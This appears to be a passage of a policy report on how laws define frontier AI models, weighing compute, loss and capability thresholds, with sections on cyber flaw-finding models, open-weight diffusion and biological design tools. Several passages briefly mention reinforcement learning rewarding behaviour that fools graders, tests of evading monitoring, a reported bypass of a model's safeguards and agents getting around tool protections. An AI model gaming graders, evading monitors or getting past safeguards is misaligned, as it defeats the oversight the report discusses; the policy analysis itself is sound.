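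Radar Digital cautions that Anthropic tested the models under differing conditions. That could account for the three-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet, but hardly for a 22-point difference. Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar scores on its public index, 142.7 and 147.1. Epoch AI found that the index's best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

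OpenAI's loss figures fit this history. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

However, two models with equal loss may have taken different amounts of compute to train. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, so o3's total under that law may be well above GPT-4o's. Kaplan's comparison is strong evidence against a threshold that counts only pretraining, but weaker evidence against one that counts all training, because it does not show how much compute the extra 22 points required. The disclosure about the 2026 models is more relevant to the state laws, because its totals include post-training and most of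 them were still below the threshold.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

Kaplan was answering a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November and argued that all developers should use loss to inform shared safety standards. Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve, even if the developer uses no more chips. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought loss was much better than compute alone for this reason.

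Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured loss on internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as expecting further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half, though he did not know what those capabilities would be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

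Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also change the loss by adjusting how they train the model or format the test, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains in its summary of the post.

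Kaplan also objects that if companies are barred from pretraining a better model, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include behaviour that merely fools the grader. A compute threshold that counts all training does not create this incentive, because moving compute from pretraining to post-training leaves the total unchanged.

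Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would seem to be in Pachocki's range of concern, although it is no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but only if both companies used the same test text. At present each uses its own private code. A public text would not work for long, because developers might train on it. An outside body would have to keep a secret one.

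Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki also wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". But Kaplan's measures have a drawback as triggers for legal duties because, like other test results, they come only after training. Loss falls somewhere between these measures and compute, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

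### Reasoning models and compute after release

The argument that reasoning models would undermine compute thresholds predates Anthropic's disclosure by almost two years. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that the main frontier AI laws, both planned and in force, assumed that companies would improve their models by scaling up pretraining. The gains from scaling were apparently slowing, and the major companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Laws based on the scale of pretraining would then target the wrong stage of development.

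A reasoning model uses compute to work through a problem before it answers, and no state law counts this toward the model's training compute. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer, and about 10^16 if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer response takes about 100 times as much compute and may succeed where the shorter one fails, but the model's legal status is the same in both cases.

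Legislators could not easily add inference compute to the threshold. The amount depends on how long customers let the model run on each problem, which nobody knows before release. The developer of a closed model can cap it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use as much as they can pay for.

Still, Caputo's argument needs some updating. Teaching a model to reason well takes reinforcement learning, whose compute SB 53 counts, so the law does not ignore reasoning altogether. Pretraining has also recovered. Mowshowitz dates OpenAI's renewed improvement to GPT-5.3 and describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although measured capability has not sped up to match. The size of the recovery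 is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on.

### What a compute threshold still catches

A compute threshold meant only as an easy first filter depends on the most capable models still taking unusual amounts of compute to train, and they probably do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, names a larger training run as a likely factor in that model's sudden improvement. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers but withheld the details.

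Nesov's estimates suggest the same. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is the state threshold. Nesov also guesses that the larger model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times that threshold. These are one forecaster's guesses, and the disclosure had just shown that an earlier one was well off. But the difference in scale is large enough to allow for a fair amount of error.

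High training compute is still good evidence that a model is highly capable, but low compute is no longer good evidence that it isn't. This is a serious weakness in a filter, because missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one.

Efficient training also affects proposals to police AI by monitoring its hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 would need about 3,200 over the same period. backslashN considered the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous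 capabilities need, and that the strongest models still seem to need a lot.

### Lowering the number to 10^25

One response to more efficient training is to keep compute as the measure but lower the threshold. Anthropic proposed this before it disclosed its own figures. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Anthropic presumably knew by then that a threshold of 10^26 would miss many of its own models.

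The venture capitalist David Sacks objected the next day in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

Sacks has a point about cost. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 7 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. As chips improve, more companies will be able to cross a fixed threshold. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower threshold would cover about twice as many new models in 2026 as the higher one. But start-ups that only adapt an existing model would use far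 less training compute, and a revenue test like SB 53's could spare small companies the heavier duties. Sacks's question also relies on compute to show who is at the frontier, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP were there.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The draft would cover more models than the three states' frontier laws do, but it would also override those laws, so Congress would have to act again before anyone could impose stricter rules on those models.

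California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, combines the lower threshold with heavier duties. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers and, according to Newsweek, let the state's emergency office order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Legislators had reasons besides compute to revisit SB 53. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered a hack by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 if legislators fix its technical problems.

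With powers like these, it matters more which companies the law covers. A start-up might accept having to publish a short report about its model, but an order to stop training could ruin it. The reference to "large" developers suggests that AB 1 would keep a company test for the evaluators, which would answer much of Sacks's objection.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 2.1 years of progress (ln 10 / ln 3). Because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, the actual figure could be anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Legislators who chose 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would probably have to reconsider it before 2030. Each further cut would also cover more unremarkable models that are cheap to train, along with the efficient ones that legislators want to regulate.

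Congress may instead keep the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act does. If the act passed in that form, AB 1's lower threshold would probably have no effect for the three years in which the act would override such state laws. A company that trained each of its models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then have duties to the European Commission if it sold them in the EU, but none under an American frontier law.

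## Whether a system must be at the frontier to be dangerous

When a law misses some capable models, how much that matters depends on where the danger comes from. On the relative account, the newest models are the dangerous ones, because they have abilities nobody has dealt with before. By the time other developers catch up, people understand those abilities and defenders have better tools. On the absolute account, a model that can give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack keeps that ability after competitors overtake it, and more people have the ability as it gets cheaper.

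Sexton leans towards the relative account, writing that each new generation of models "resets the questions we have to ask". In a footnote to her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes a more specific version that she had heard from others. They argue that defenders can always use the best model against anything weaker. For example, a new model could protect networks from hackers who use last year's, or help develop a vaccine against a virus that an older model helped someone design.

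Price data support the absolute account. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of running two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. If n people have access to a dangerous ability, a is the share of them who try to misuse it, and q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is:

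S = n × a × q

Suppose a developer gives a model to 1,000 users, and an equally capable one later reaches 100 million people. If the same share of both groups would misuse it, defenders have to make each attack 100,000 times less likely to succeed to keep the expected number of successful attacks from rising. Developers vet early users, so the share who would misuse the model is probably lower at first, which makes the defenders' task even harder. On the relative account, defences improve about that fast, while on the absolute account they usually don't.

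Using the best AI models for defence sometimes works. Once a software company fixes a flaw, attacks that rely on it fail against everyone who has installed the update. Defending against biological threats is harder, because even if a model helps design a vaccine, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Toner accepts that using the best models for defence can work "to some extent in some cases", but treats it as one part of a broader strategy.

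### Thresholds set at a dangerous ability

People who think a model's danger depends on its abilities rather than its rank among other models naturally favor a capability threshold, which applies to any model with a specified dangerous ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this as the most common kind of threshold in developers' safety frameworks. The developer names an ability that would pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and contagious pathogen. The developer then tests its models for that ability and must add protections to any model that has it, or hold that model back.

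The Forum sees capability thresholds as a compromise between limits on training compute and limits on risk itself. Aviation regulators limit risk directly by specifying an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of accident data, and nobody can yet produce reliable estimates of that kind for AI. Capabilities are easier to test than risks and more closely related to harm than compute is. The Forum warns that capability thresholds still don't account for how people will use a system after release, and that developers have not settled how to decide when a model has crossed one.

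A capability threshold can also become relative to other available models without anyone noticing. Developers usually ask how much a model adds to what people could do without it, so the answer depends on which other tools they count. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI compared its models' help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. Meta, as the Forum describes its approach, asks whether a model could "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. If three competitors already sell equally dangerous models, a fourth would pass Meta's test but fail OpenAI's, which doesn't count tools released after 2021.

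Developers measure this help with uplift trials, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model and others attempt it without. Suppose five of ten people succeed with the model and two of ten without. The model seems to have multiplied the success rate by 2.5. But if it made no difference and the seven successes were split between the groups at random, the group with the model would still get five or more of them about 17% of the time. Larger trials would reduce this uncertainty, but they are slow, and developers release new models every few months. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule that out.

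Hacking tests need fewer volunteers, but their results are also uncertain. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so the same test could easily have missed Kimi K3's ability. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-protected company.

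Estimates of a model's capabilities can change even when its name does not. In May 2026, UK AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than the one it had previously reported on. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

A company following its own framework can handle this uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Legislators who wanted to impose penalties would have to specify how many attempts a model gets, how much computing it may use on each, and what success rate counts. They would also have to avoid rewarding developers who find nothing because they test half-heartedly.

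The law would also need to say whether testers should switch off a model's safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters that stopped it from making any progress on the company's hacking tests. The longer definition in Biden's executive order covered dangerous models even if they had safeguards. That is the only sensible rule for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

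California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and requires them to explain those thresholds in their published frameworks. Legislators therefore did not have to write a test that would soon be out of date. But the law's compute and revenue tests still exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

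### The adaptation buffer

Toner agrees that danger depends on what a system can do, not on how close it is to the frontier, but doubts that governments can keep an ability from spreading for long. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few largest training runs. If it wants to keep a particular ability from terrorists, it has to watch everyone who can reproduce that ability, a group that grows every year.

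Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed a nonproliferation policy modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard their models' weights and build in safeguards. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly write, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

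Toner proposes instead using the "adaptation buffer", the essay's term for the time between when a dangerous ability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During this time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, they could help power and water companies rework their security, encourage firms to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease detection. Toner offers these as examples and claims no expertise in either field.

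Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new model private for some months, which delays wide access. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, which gives everyone more notice. Toner believed in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this.

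Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar position a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

Toner admits that the strategy could fail. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or the necessary defences might prove too hard to build. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner also does not think adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself.

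### What defenders did with their head start in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. This arrangement, Project Glasswing, was close to a deliberate adaptation buffer. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, and predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

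| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 from June |
| April | GPT-5.5, somewhat weaker on UK AISI's simulated networks | The general public by June |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | The general public, with safeguards |
| July | Kimi K3, well below the frontier | Anyone, as open weights |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners, then anyone within weeks |
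| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's customers, then anyone from November |

The public got access to this level of ability, behind safeguards, within about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. That version, Fable 5, passes requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and outside testers had found no general way around the filters, though UK AISI had made progress towards one.

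Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and the company shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials apparently believed someone had found a way to bypass the safeguards. The company objected that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Anthropic later restored access.

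Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound for a single model, because withdrawing that model gains little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If every developer could use the argument, though, any dangerous ability would be excusable as soon as two companies had it.

Open-weight models took a few months longer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. If the testers used the public version of Fable 5, its filters may have lowered its score. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may have fallen a little short of Mythos Preview.

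UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is clearer evidence. It found that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither model could complete the hardest one. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 at least as capable as Mythos Preview in most cases, so about seven months passed between restricted access to this level of capability in April and open weights in November. Anthropic had forecast in June that many of its rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot published the weights slightly sooner, after about five.

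Moonshot's own conduct fits the absolute account. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The model was behind the best closed models, but Moonshot still considered part of its ability too dangerous to release.

Defenders found far more flaws during the buffer than they could fix. By late May, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

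Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75, or about 12 a week since the April announcement. Fixing all 3,900 within seven months would have required an average of about 130 a week. The early rate understates what maintainers could do, because many had only just received the reports and some fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers, often volunteers, told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

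Companies that control their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a product that ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The relative account looks strongest for these companies because they had good models, their own engineers and the authority to change the software. It looks weaker for a water utility that depends on old code nobody is paid to maintain.

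How much harm followed is harder to establish. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had, in Lambert's view, crossed the same threshold, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. Disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then surged and more hacks were reported, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works.

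Lambert's evidence counts against the most alarming predictions. Public infrastructure had not collapsed, and defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed. But defenders had already been patching for five months when Lambert's open-weight model arrived. An open release of Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers and defenders the same model on the same day, so the mild results in autumn are weak evidence of what would have happened then.

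### Biological design models and the 10^23 threshold

A narrow model may be dangerous without being near the frontier, which is presumably why governments at Bletchley mentioned narrow AI in their definition. Biological design models are the usual example. Developers train them on DNA or protein sequences much as they train language models on text. Most of these models cannot answer a question in English, but scientists use them to predict what a genetic change will do or to propose new molecules for medicines and vaccines.

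Regulators worry because knowledge of how a sequence affects a living thing can be used for harm as well as for medicine. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that malicious actors could engineer more dangerous pathogens with tools that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate. At a January 2026 meeting of experts reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants stressed that chatbots can spread relevant knowledge to more people, while others focused on specialised tools that might let skilled people do more. In the formula, a chatbot mainly increases n, the number of people with access to a dangerous ability, whereas a design model could make each successful attack worse, which S does not measure.

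Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data to report to the government if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. (The EU also has a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but it uses it to help identify general-purpose models, and a model that handles only proteins is not one.) At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size would cost about $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

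Some biological models easily exceeded the biological threshold. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on genomes from across the tree of life, has 40 billion parameters and processed about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA in training. The usual formula puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the biological threshold but about a forty-fifth of the general one. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and would have been exempt.

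The order's lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, which left a gap. Suppose a developer trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and devoted 5% of that to biological sequences. The biological part alone, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed Evo 2's entire training compute, but neither the lower threshold nor the general one would cover the model. The order lapsed before this mattered much. The later frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have no lower threshold for biology, so they would not cover Evo 2.

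Researchers have become more concerned since then, though the evidence is still thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. It also found many of the studies speculative or poorly documented, which makes its conclusion less reliable.

By July 2026, attention had moved to AI agents that use biological tools. Many of these tools are hard for non-specialists to operate, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites early tests in which agents could already choose suitable tools and run them. An agent and a tool may therefore pose a risk together that neither poses alone, and the Forum wants developers to test them in combination. It also reports experiments suggesting that protections built into individual tools are unlikely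 to be enough, because a capable agent may bypass them.

General-purpose models are also gaining the abilities of specialized ones. Anthropic tested its Mythos models on one step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. Without specific training for the task, they made better predictions than specialized protein models. In another project, Mythos 5 designed and trained a small model to match cell types across animal species, and the small model outperformed a recently published one 100 times its size. Neither task was dangerous, and two successes do not show that general models can replace biological tools. But if agents can build small, capable biological tools on request, a compute threshold for such tools will miss more and more of them.

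The danger of a smaller model therefore depends partly on frontier models. A biological model of modest size may be of little use to a novice until a much more capable agent can operate it. The agent's developer can refuse to help or watch for misuse, but that control disappears once an open-weight model can do the same work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did, and noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

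Some protections work whatever model an attacker uses. In August 2026, the research organisation RAND recommended nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons, including controlling access to the most sensitive tools and datasets and to the materials needed to make a weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). RAND also regards public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack is less attractive if a country can contain it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether the customer used a frontier model, a ten-year-old program or a textbook. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening catches some of the dangerous sequences that AI has altered, but expects companies will have to keep updating it as design tools improve.
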